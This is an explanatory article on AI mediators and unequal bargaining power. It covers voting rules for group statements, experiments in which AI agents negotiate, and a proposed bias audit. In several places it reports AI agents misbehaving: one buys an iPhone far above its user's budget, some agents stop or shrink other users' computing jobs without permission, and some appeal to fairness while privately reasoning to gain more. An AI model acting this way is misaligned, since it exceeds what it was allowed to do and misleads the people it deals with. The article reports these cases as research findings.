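Tessler and colleagues also measured how far the statements leaned toward each side. They used a language model to turn every text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, and then found the direction in which texts that agreed with a proposal differed from texts that disagreed. This gave every opinion and every group statement a position on a single line. They then estimated the minority's weight, w, in this formula:

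statement = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position

Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their weight in the initial statements was 0.29, on a scale where 0 ignores the minority and 0.5 is an even compromise. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36, so minorities ended up with somewhat more influence on the text than their numbers alone would give them.

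This is the best evidence that the machine doesn't simply side with the majority, but a position on a line is a crude measure of influence. A statement that backs the majority's policy and adds two sentences about the minority's worries could have the same position as one that changes the policy to address those worries. The measure is also noisy. The positions of people's written opinions correlated at only 0.64 with the ratings they gave when researchers asked them directly.

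Chooi and colleagues raise the separate problem that the result holds only on average. Even with an average weight of 0.36, the minority could have had no influence in some groups.

### Whether agreement is the right aim

Some critics object to seeking agreement at all. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overemphasizes agreement, confines participation to a private space, and leaves people little to do but produce and rate opinions. Once everybody has endorsed a statement, it is also harder for a minority to keep objecting.

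Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that a group statement can reflect a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process even if they don't share all of its views. The machine's designers have since described common ground more broadly, suggesting that a statement could set out where the group agrees and where it remains divided, and so provide an agenda for later negotiations.

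That is a good answer to the charge that a shared statement must hide disagreement. But the designers trained the machine to maximize approval, so the group will choose a draft that records a disagreement only if enough members prefer it to the alternatives. A majority that doesn't want the objections included can vote for a draft that omits them.

The reply also doesn't address the complaint about privacy. Writing alone protects people with minority views from being shouted down and lets them stay anonymous, but it also keeps them from finding allies or winning over a neighbor in conversation. In *Position*, a paper in favor of using AI in public deliberation, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) propose that AI help people reflect and understand each other without drawing conclusions for them. They also warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views.

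### How AI summaries treat unusual opinions

A mediator writing for 300 people can't give each of them a sentence, as it could for five, so it has to leave things out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI summaries reflect people's views at that scale. The researchers asked ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and health care, and collected 300 opinions from Americans on each. Another 4,500 people wrote down their own opinion and then judged an AI summary of other people's opinions, including how well it reflected their own perspective. The resulting dataset, DeliberationBank, contains the 3,000 opinions and 4,500 judgments.

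Testing 18 language models on every opinion would have taken far too many human judges, so they trained a small model on the human judgments to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion. They then compared minority opinions with the rest.

Minority opinions scored about 0.036 lower on average. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the difference was only 0.001, so chance doesn't plausibly explain the gap. The gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for each of the 18 models, so switching models would make little difference.

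The gap of 0.036 is modest in absolute terms. Given how the researchers converted the human ratings, it equals about 0.3 points on the five-point scale that people used. That adds up across thousands of people, but few individuals could tell from a single summary that it underrepresented their views.

The consistency is also less impressive than it seems, because the same small model judged all 18 summarizers, and its scores correlated at only about 0.48 with human judgments. If the model tends to underrate how well summaries cover unusual opinions, the gap would appear for every summarizer, and the random groups would not reveal the problem.

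In this test, the researchers also used "minority" in a special sense, to mean texts that software identified as unlike the others, even compared with texts from the same side or on the same theme. One person liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Another used AI to help ferment kombucha. These people may well belong to the larger camp, and a fair summary of 300 opinions would probably leave out a detail like the kombucha.

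The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries also represented those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. Most of these people were not the ones whose texts the software had picked out, and they often sounded unsure of what they thought. Neither the software's selection nor people's own answers isolate a group that would lose a vote, so DeliberationBank is better evidence that AI summaries underrepresent unusual views than that they favor the larger side.

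### Giving minorities a veto

Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every group, however its members vote. They propose the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Under this standard, some of the people can block a statement if they all prefer enough of the alternatives to it. The more people object, the fewer alternatives they need. They can block a statement if:

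share of possible statements they all prefer to it > 1 − their share of the group

The core consists of the statements that nobody can block.

Suppose ten people are choosing among ten statements. Seven rank statement X first, and the other three rank it last. The Schulze method picks X because it beats every other statement by seven votes to three. But the three make up 30 percent of the group, so they can block any statement if they all prefer more than 70 percent of the statements to it. They all prefer the other nine statements, or 90 percent, to X, so they block X.

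The majority keeps most of its power. If the seven agree on their whole ranking, they can block the six statements they like least, so the winner has to be one of their top four. The three can block at most two statements. They can block X, and they can also block the statement they rank second to last, but only if they agree on which one that is.

A simple procedure finds a statement in the core. Nine of the ten people take turns striking out the statement they like least among those remaining, and the last one left wins. The first of the three to have a turn strikes out X. For large populations, Chooi and colleagues have an AI system generate many drafts and let randomly chosen people strike them out. They proved that the number of drafts and turns required depends on how precise the guarantee should be, not on the size of the population.

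The Schulze method was attractive because it in effect treats interchangeable statements as a single candidate, but this feature has a flaw that the veto also protects people from. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone regards as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. Under the Schulze method, the insult can win if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto rule, even a small minority can block the insult, because its members prefer 99 percent of the statements to it.

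Such cases may be rare. Chooi and colleagues tested several voting methods on a varied set of Americans simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each test had 100 people and 100 statements, but the voting methods were given only 20 of each. They scored each winner by how much harder blocking would have to become before nobody could block it, so a winner that already couldn't be blocked scored 0. On abortion, the Schulze method's winners averaged 0.011, which put them nearly in the core. Picking the statement with the most first-choice votes did much worse, at 0.087.

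The researchers also had a language model read the 20 statements and write a common-ground statement of its own. It did well with a politically mixed population but badly when all the simulated people were conservatives:

| How the abortion statement was chosen | Mixed population | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto method | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Written by a language model | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Picked at random | 0.061 | 0.175 |

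Among the conservatives, a random statement was better than the model's attempt at common ground. Chooi and colleagues had expected this kind of problem because developers train language models to suit the general population. Describing the people to the model roughly halved the problem. The tests involved no real people, but they suggest that a model's leanings can disadvantage a group, as a majority can.

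### Two parties and the choice of drafts

The veto rule also works for two companies. Each is half of the group, so it can block any draft it likes less than its median draft. The result doesn't depend on either company's fallback, as it does under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules.

Suppose an AI mediator drafts deals between the retailer and the supplier by dividing both issues at random, with every division equally likely. For each company, half of these drafts are worth more than 50 points and half are worth less. Each company can therefore block any draft worth less than 50 points to it. Together, they can block any draft if other drafts would be better for both. This leaves only the efficient deals worth at least 50 points to each company, which range from 50 points for the retailer and 78.6 for the supplier to 78.6 for the retailer and 50 for the supplier.

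The supplier now has the same protection as the retailer, although the supplier's fallback is worth 10 points and the retailer's is worth 50. The rule still allows the Nash deal, at 72.9 and 63.3, but not the equal-gains deal, which would leave the supplier with 42. The rule limits only what the mediator proposes, so if the retailer's fallback were worth 75 points, the retailer could still refuse most of these deals.

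The protection depends on the quality of the drafts. Suppose the language model has learned from contracts written by large buyers, and every draft gives the retailer at least half of the payment issue. If the drafts are otherwise random, the median draft is worth 57.5 points to the retailer and 32.5 to the supplier. The supplier's guaranteed minimum has fallen by 17.5 points, even though both companies' preferences and fallbacks are the same as before. A stronger party could therefore control the division by supplying the templates, without changing the voting rule.

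Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the voters must find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other options, picking a group member at random, writing a draft from that person's point of view, and repeating this many times. In the ten-person group, about seven drafts in ten would then come from the majority's side. If each side prefers all of its own drafts to the other side's, the seven majority members can block every minority draft, while the three minority members can block only the two majority drafts they like least.

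With two companies, each would supply half of the drafts. If both asked for everything in every draft, neither could block the other's demands, because each would prefer exactly half of the drafts to those demands and the rule requires more than half. For the veto to work, the mix has to include some compromises.

### Several statements instead of one

Another approach, generative social choice, uses an AI system to write several statements instead of one. Each statement represents part of the group, and the statements can contradict each other. Fish and colleagues proposed the idea and tried it with hundreds of participants, producing five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

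Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, added a limit on the total length of the statements. If nine people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make the group look evenly split. Their rule therefore divides the words in proportion to the number of people who hold each view. With 100 words available, the nine get 90 and the tenth gets 10.

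One study tested a system for drafting shared statements on comments from 41 people about how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. The language model GPT-4o rated how well each person's assigned statement matched their comment on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 3.54, compared with 3.06 when GPT-4o wrote all the statements from a single prompt. The participants didn't rate the statements, so this is weak evidence that they would have felt represented.

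A minority large enough to get its own statement is sure to be heard this way. But a set of conflicting statements isn't an agreement. A city council can read the minority's ten words and then follow only the other 90. The method is better suited to the early stage of a negotiation, when a mediator needs to know which interests exist, than to the end, when the parties need one text to sign.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

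Most of these systems have been tested only in low-stakes settings. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to use AI between groups with very unequal power during a war. From April to July 2024, the researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organizations, and more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

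The organizers expected more people from some sides than from others and didn't want to turn anyone away to even out the numbers. They also knew that participants would suspect the other side could rig the results. So they began with separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, for Palestinian citizens of Israel, and for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. All three groups then joined a common dialogue.

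In each dialogue, participants answered questions anonymously and voted on each other's answers. Software estimated how they would have voted on the answers they hadn't seen. The organizers then ranked each answer mainly by its level of agreement in the group that liked it least, so being larger didn't help a group get its way. Suppose one group has 70 people and the other has 30. An answer with 95 percent support in the larger group and 40 percent in the smaller has 78.5 percent support overall. An answer with 75 percent support in both groups has less support overall but ranks higher, because its lowest support in either group is 75 percent.

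A language model combined the top answers into clear statements, keeping the participants' own words where it could. Human experts reviewed the statements, and the participants voted on them. The final dialogue produced five statements addressed to world leaders and five to residents of the region. At least 84 percent of participants on every side supported each statement.

That is impressive agreement during a war, but the participants already worked for peace. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study and not research, and they had no comparison group working without AI. The statements to world leaders also made demands on other people, so neither side had to give up land, security or money by endorsing them. Unequal power would matter most in negotiating those concessions.

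Ranking by the least supportive group also has a drawback for the weaker side, because it protects the stronger group from statements it dislikes too. If the stronger side rejects the weaker side's most important demand, that demand drops out, and the shared statement covers only what the stronger side can accept. Neutral wording raises a similar difficulty. Konya and colleagues left terms such as "occupation" out of their own account to keep it politically neutral, but acknowledged that such terms are central to many participants' experience.

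The rule also protects only the groups that the organizers define in advance. People from Gaza shared a group with people from the West Bank, so they could be a minority inside it. The veto core would protect any set of people who agree, even if the organizers had not defined them as a group. Konya and colleagues could have defined more groups, but each extra one makes it more likely that a wrong estimate for a few people will push a good statement down the ranking. So they also used a second ranking method, adapted from the one behind Community Notes on the social network X, which finds the main division among participants from their votes.

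According to the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025), the Alliance extended the project, which began with 420 peacebuilders, to the Israeli public in 2025 and found openness to regional normalization that includes recognizing a Palestinian state.

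## When one side has better skills or a better AI agent

A party can also be stronger because it negotiates better or has a better AI agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart already uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. A small supplier may have only its owner or a cheaper agent to bargain for it.

A gap in skill or agent quality can hurt the weaker side before a mediator gets involved. If a better agent wins the retailer three quarters of each issue instead of half, and an AI mediator then uses the Nash rule to improve the signed deal, the supplier ends up with 41.7 points instead of 70, even though the mediator treats both sides alike.

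### A market in which AI agents did the bargaining

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. An agent then bargained for each of them on Slack without consulting them again.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. In one of the Opus-only markets, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged their goods according to those deals.

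In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Using all four markets, Anthropic estimated that the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was selling. The estimated price differences may be somewhat too large because the agents chose whom to deal with, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

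People hardly noticed the difference between the agents. On a seven-point fairness scale with 4 in the middle, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. People with Opus were 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals, but this difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

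These numbers are too small to prove that people felt no difference. The average fairness rating may also hide perceived unfairness, because Anthropic describes the two ends of the scale as unfair to one party and unfair to the other. If the ends stood for buyers and sellers, people who overpaid and people who sold too cheaply would have pulled the average in opposite directions.

Even so, an AI mediator's operator can't rely on people's satisfaction to tell whether one side had a weak agent. The employees saw their results from all four markets before answering, though not which model had produced them, so they had more information than most people would. A supplier normally sees only its own contract, not the one a better agent would have won. Some minority claimants in the Albuquerque court were also satisfied with poor terms.

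In other tests, the side with the weaker agent also got a worse deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of AI agents bargaining over consumer goods, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. Agents can also disobey their users. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent bought one for $900.

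Access to agents and the number each person can run can matter as well as agent quality, and *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) considers all three. For example, a retailer with many agents could negotiate with every rival supplier at the same time, and so improve its fallback before it talks to a mediator. Sharp and colleagues think agents could also narrow existing gaps, since a small supplier with a good agent could negotiate like a purchasing department without having one.

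### AI help for one side or for both

*When AI Joins the Table* (Rana, 2025) tested both possibilities with 120 senior executives. They played two law firms negotiating the sale of a collection of law books, with several issues they could trade against each other. The buyer, the seller, both or neither could use a language model. Those with access had an hour to prepare with it and could consult it again during a three-minute break in the 35-minute negotiation. The executives had taken a two-and-a-half-hour course on using such models to negotiate.

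When only the buyer had AI help, buyers did 48.2 percent better than sellers, and when only the seller had it, sellers did 40.6 percent better than buyers. When both had it, joint gains were 84.4 percent higher than when neither did, and the two sides' results differed by only 2.2 percent. Each condition had only 15 negotiations, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that giving both sides equal help can increase joint gains without favoring either side.

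The figures for one-sided help compare the two sides with each other, so they don't show that the unassisted side lost anything. For example, two executives might make $100,000 each without help, and $250,000 in total when the buyer has help. If the buyer did 48.2 percent better than the seller, the buyer would get about $149,000 and the seller about $101,000. The seller would get much less than the buyer, but slightly more than if neither had help.

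Rana has given conflicting accounts of how the executives found these gains. According to the study's abstract, information sharing rose by 28.7 percent. But according to the notes to *The Future of Negotiation*, an episode of Rana's podcast AI meets Negotiation Expertise, the larger joint gains came from negotiations with less information sharing. In another episode, *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, Rana suggested that the executives had already explored the other side's interests with the language model, so they had less need to ask about them. Rana called this a theory that needed much more research.

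The disagreement matters for weaker parties, who risk more by revealing their priorities. If AI preparation lets a supplier guess what the retailer wants and propose a suitable package, the supplier may not have to reveal its own priorities to anyone. If the gains came from sharing more information, the supplier would still have to take that risk, and a mediator who kept the supplier's information private would be more useful.

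### How AI agents respond to leverage

Human negotiators with a better fallback usually get a larger share. Early tests suggested that AI agents often ignore such advantages. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In six versions, the researchers told the agents that one or both sides had a good or bad fallback and were under low or high time pressure.

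Each model's prices mostly changed little between versions of the negotiation. When the agents had details about the house and its neighborhood, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 in all six versions, the best possible for the buyer. GPT-4.1-nano's was close to $235,000 in all six. With o4-mini, strong sellers got lower prices ($226,300) than weak ones ($235,000). Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but all four models they tested were small, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

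Liang and Xu tested newer and larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in negotiations over a supply contract between a buyer and a seller. Neither side had an alternative to the deal, so the more patient side had more power. The two sides took turns making offers, and each round of delay reduced what a deal was worth to them. A patient party kept 90 percent of the value after each round, and an impatient one kept as little as 40 percent.

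In the standard theory, each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. Let x be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, and y the seller's share when the seller proposes. If the buyer keeps 90 percent of the value after a delay and the seller keeps 40 percent:

x = 1 − 0.4y and y = 1 − 0.9x

This gives x of about 0.94 and y of about 0.16. So the patient buyer should get 94 percent if it goes first and 84 percent if the seller does. Liang and Xu's own benchmark also allows for the buyer knowing more than the seller about customer demand. The table compares that benchmark with the buyer's actual share, in percent.

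| More patient side | Theory | Same model on both sides | Top models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 91 | 71 | 81 |
| Seller | 13 | 40 | 46 |

The models responded to patience, but less than the theory predicts. An impatient buyer got 40 percent instead of the predicted 13, and an impatient seller got 29 percent instead of the predicted 9.

Patience explained far more of the division than the buyer's type of demand, who made the first offer, or the model's general level of capability. But those four factors together accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in shares. The division also varied with the company that made the model, though Liang and Xu can't say why. When the same model played both sides, buyers' shares averaged 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50 percent with Google's and 40 percent with OpenAI's.

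Language models also differ in how they use information. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the better-informed side got the smaller share with all five models tested. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly reports that telling a seller's agent what the buyer wanted helped the buyer more than the seller, because the agent tended to accommodate those wishes. But in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier's agent that knew the most a buyer would pay used this to start the negotiation at a high price.

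### Whether ignoring power protects the weaker party

The evidence is mixed on whether an AI mediator that gave less weight to power than human negotiators do would help the supplier. Liang and Xu's results offer some support, because the impatient side did better than the theory predicts whether it was buying or selling. Shah and colleagues' results don't support it, because a model that always settles at $225,000 protects weak buyers but hurts weak sellers. A party has no way of knowing which of these patterns its mediator will follow.

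Errors in both directions don't cancel out, either, because the stronger party can refuse deals that hurt it. Suppose a mediator is equally likely to propose a deal worth 88 points to the retailer and 28 to the supplier, or one worth 42 to the retailer and 82 to the supplier. The supplier would average 55 points if both sides always accepted. But the retailer's fallback is worth 50, so it accepts the first deal and rejects the second. If the talks then end, the supplier gets 28 points half the time and its fallback of 10 the other half, for an average of 19.

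A model that ignores one kind of power may exploit another. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four AI agents shared a common pool of resources. Giving one agent a dominant role made payoffs less equal, by an average of 4 to 21 percent depending on the version. In the most unequal version, dominant agents running on GPT-4o-mini took 95.5 percent of what remained in the pool, while those running on OpenAI's o3 took 20.5 percent. GPT-4o-mini had ignored fallbacks when it bargained over a house. One likely reason for the difference is that the dominant agent could take resources directly, without having to use an advantage to negotiate a better price.

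Stronger parties also have good reason to make their agents use whatever power they have. Liang and Xu point out that a company can tell its agent to bargain as if the company could wait longer than it really can. An AI mediator therefore shouldn't take an agent's willingness to wait as evidence that its client can wait.

So insensitivity to power is not much of a safeguard. It helps the weaker party when it consistently pulls deals toward an even split that the stronger side will accept, but a mediator could do this more reliably by declaring an even split, or some other standard, at the start.

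The right to refuse a deal also protects a party less when its agent is weak. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would lose money. The most capable models never accepted one when bargaining against a copy of themselves. Negotiations between the least capable models ended in a contract that lost money for one side 19.2 percent of the time, and with GPT-4o-mini the figure was 36.2 percent. Buyers accepted such contracts more often than sellers, probably because a seller only had to check that the payment covered its costs, while a buyer had to estimate its sales. As with the poorly informed buyers in Van den Abbeele and colleagues' lease experiment, acceptance doesn't prove that a deal is worth having. Checking the arithmetic for both sides before anyone signs would be an easy precaution.

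### Wording, order and identity

The way parties express themselves can also affect an AI mediator. Language models that grade texts sometimes rate one higher because it comes first or is longer. Mediation is different from grading fixed texts because the parties can answer, correct the mediator and refuse its proposals. Suppose the retailer's agent sends six well-organized pages and the supplier's owner sends three hurried lines. The mediator might treat the retailer's demands as firm and the supplier's as negotiable, or it might ask the supplier for more detail. Grading tests can reveal a risk of bias, but only actual mediations can show whether that bias changes the deal.

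Tests of bargaining are a little closer to mediation than tests of judging, although the AI system still represents one side when it bargains. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the order of offers made little difference to the buyers' share, which was 54.1 percent of the value when they made the first offer and 52.8 percent when they made the second.

Whether the agents could exchange messages mattered more. When the researchers allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent with GPT-5 mini, but the split shifted toward the seller with Google's two stronger models. Removing the conversation therefore doesn't change the split in a predictable direction. Some agents also appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about how to get more for their own side, so a mediator shouldn't take such appeals as evidence that an offer is fair.

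The evidence on tone is mixed. MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI Meets Negotiation* reports that AI agents designed to build rapport consistently did better than those designed to dominate. In Project Deal, telling an agent to be aggressive made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

Identity can have an indirect effect through the instructions people write. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's demographics and prompting styles affected how well their agents performed. If some groups write less effective instructions, their agents will bring weaker offers even to an unbiased mediator. None of these experiments tested a mediator or varied dialect or flattery.

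### One shared AI system or one for each party

One way to avoid unequal agents is to have a single AI system serve everyone, as Yang and Nyarko's mediator did when it interviewed both buyer and seller. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one shared agent with separate agents for each user in 77 scenarios where people wanted more of something than was available. For example, researchers shared a computing budget, and patients competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic.

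The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when separate agents could message each other. The computing and software figures are percentages of the best possible value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out.

| Task | Opus 5: shared | Opus 5: separate | Sonnet 5: shared | Sonnet 5: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
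| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic appointments | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a special request. The shared agent honored the request about twice as often as separate agents did. Separate agents often placed the order before reading the message that contained the request. In the cases where separate Opus 5 agents had failed, they honored the request 73 percent of the time when the software made them read their messages first, compared with 46 percent when the researchers simply ran the cases again.

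However, separate agents don't necessarily do worse. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised their success rate to 95 percent with Opus 5 and 92 percent with Sonnet 5, well above the shared agent's rate without those instructions.

The shared agent also had an easier job than a mediator, because it decided for everyone, as an arbitrator would, and no user could reject the result. Users also had no reason to hide anything from it. Paliskara and colleagues did not vary the users' power, and they mainly measured the group's results, which can improve even if one member ends up worse off. When researchers shared a computing budget, separate agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually had a higher total value. Opus 5 agents never did it, and they spread the results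 more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or the OpenAI models did.

People who negotiate without an AI agent may still benefit when others use one. In Zhu and colleagues' chip-trading game, players who could have used a Delegate but made all their own offers earned 21.6 percent more than players in games without AI, and slightly more than players who did use the Delegate. The researchers suggest that the Delegates made better offers available to everyone. But neither the 21.6 percent increase nor the Delegate's effect on the group's total earnings remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The players who ignored the Delegate may also have been better traders to begin with. All three players in each game had access to the same help, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one side has it.

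An agent can even be a disadvantage when many people use similar ones. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) warned groups of travelers that others might follow the same route advice. In groups of 15 AI agents and 5 humans, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the humans' trips averaged 44, because the agents all avoided the same nearly empty road.

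In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose starting mediation earlier, when the parties choose their agents. In one of their examples, two companies each choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second company can also use a tool that looks up market prices, which makes bargaining more efficient but shifts power toward that company. If each company does what is best for itself, both choose cheap models, the second uses the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, at 3.91 and 4.23, but each could then gain by changing its own choice.

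Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a platform could ban the tool. The companies would still choose cheap models, and their total payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. But the first company's payoff would rise to 4.62 while the second's would fall to 3.85. If the first company were a retailer and the second a small supplier that used the tool to find out what others charge, the ban would take away the supplier's main source of power and give the whole increase to the retailer.

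Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested their idea on data from real bargaining between 13 language models. Limiting both sides to a selection of Google's Gemini models raised the total payoff by 11 percent. Recommending particular pairs of models, with discounts for following the advice, raised it by 30 percent, though the discounts cost about a third of that increase. They acknowledge that some parties could lose from such measures and suggest requiring that none do. Their own ban on the price tool would not meet that requirement. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) point out that each new release changes the agents available and that extra options can make the outcome worse, so a platform would also have to keep revising its rules.

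*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two simpler remedies, which are to give everyone access to a basic agent and to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The first could help a supplier that would otherwise have no agent, but the supplier's agent would still be weaker than the retailer's. Whether the second works depends on what counts as ability. In Liang and Xu's experiment, Alibaba's best model did nearly as well as its rivals at creating value, but when it sold to the best models from Google and OpenAI, it kept only 27 percent of that value. A platform that matched agents by general ability would have treated these models as equals.

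## How to audit an AI mediator for bias

Using one AI mediator for both sides avoids the problem of unequal agents, but the mediator may still favor one side. Acceptance rates and satisfaction ratings are unlikely to reveal this bias. Researchers have tested language models for bias in giving advice, judging cases and bargaining. But they have not yet run an experiment with an AI mediator in which they first state a standard for dividing the gains and then vary the parties' power.

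The audit proposed here would do both. The auditor has the operator declare a standard, scores cases with known payoffs, swaps details that should not matter, changes one party's fallback, and compares the results with those from human mediators and from negotiations without a mediator. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, mainly on AI systems that were not mediating.

### Declaring a standard and scoring cases

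The operator first states in writing how the mediator should divide the gains. Otherwise, the operator could wait for the results and pick whichever standard made them look fair. In the retailer and supplier example, a mediator that gave the supplier an average share of 0.60 would favor the retailer by the Nash standard, under which the supplier should get 0.70, but favor the supplier by the equal gains standard, under which it should get 0.50.

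If the mediator revises signed deals, the operator must also say which fallbacks count. For example, if the first deal is worth 75 points to the retailer and 25 to the supplier, an efficient revision that makes neither party worse off can give the supplier anywhere from 0.28 to 0.66 of the total gain.

The auditor writes test cases that give each party a score for every possible agreement and for its fallback if there is no deal. Testers or AI systems play the parties, see only their own scores, and talk to the mediator as real users would. The auditor records whether they agree and what each side gets.

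The weaker party's share is the main measure of division, but it can mislead on its own. A deal worth 57.5 points to the retailer and 27.5 to the supplier has the same share as the Nash deal, 0.70, but leaves both sides far worse off, so the auditor should also report joint gains. The share is meaningless if one side ends up below its fallback, so the auditor should count such deals separately.

Failed talks have no share either, and leaving them out can make a mediator look better than it is. Suppose one mediator settles half of its cases with the full trade, and another settles four fifths of its cases with the Nash deal. The supplier's share is higher with the first (0.75 against 0.70). But if failed talks count as zero gain, the supplier averages 30 points per case with the first and about 43 with the second.

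Some of the cases should be symmetric. If both companies have a fallback of 10, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules all give each company 70 points. A mediator that kept giving retailers 74 and suppliers 61 would be favoring retailers by all three standards. The same AI system should play both the retailer and the supplier, so that a difference in bargaining skill can't explain the gap.

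Few studies of AI mediators come close to this kind of scoring. Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction instead of payoffs, as did Chen and colleagues. The jersey experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* scored payoffs but did not vary the fallbacks. Liang and Xu compared shares with a theoretical benchmark but had no mediator.

### Swapping details that should not matter

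In a swap test, the auditor runs the same case twice and changes one detail, such as a party's name, how fluently it writes, how much it writes, or whose statement the mediator reads first. The payoffs and fallbacks stay the same, so the deal should too. AI systems are better suited than people to play the parties in this test, because people would remember the first run.

The order in which the model reads the interviews is the easiest detail to swap. In Yang and Nyarko's system, one instance of the model read both private interviews before drafting a proposal, so one had to come first. An auditor could reverse the order and see whether the proposal changed.

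Tests of AI judges suggest that it is worth checking whether the order in which the parties' positions are presented affects a mediator. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed the verdict in 24 percent of pairs with the most consistent model and 53 percent with the least consistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger models were less sensitive to order and less biased toward answers padded with harmless filler, but one of the better models still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the order was reversed. A mediator doesn't have to pick a winner, so these percentages don't predict how often a deal would change.

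The closest existing test of writing style is *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026). Language models rewrote consumer complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education levels and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved no action, a nonmonetary remedy or money.

Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people did slightly better, but the share that got money never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. Style mattered more for individuals, with two versions of the same complaint getting different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time. An audit of a mediator should therefore report both the average change in a party's payoff and how often a swap changes the deal. If half of the swaps lowered the supplier's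 payoff by 10 points and the other half raised it by 10, the average change would be zero even though every swap changed the supplier's payoff.

A swap can also change the facts by accident. Two other language models checked a sample of Priest's rewrites. One flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3 percent of them, and the other in 11.7 percent. In mediation, the risk is probably greater because a party's words are also evidence of its priorities. If a rewrite turns "we can't make payroll without this money" into "prompt payment would be helpful", the mediator has a good reason to propose a different deal. The auditor should have someone who hasn't seen the results check that each pair of statements conveys the same priorities.

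The auditor also needs to know that the test can detect bias. Priest edited the facts of some complaints, for example by adding a documented bank error, and found that all three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to relevant facts as to style. So the systems were taking in what they read, and style still had only small effects. For a mediator, the auditor could secretly instruct one copy to favor the retailer by a known number of points, and check that the audit measures a bias of about that size.

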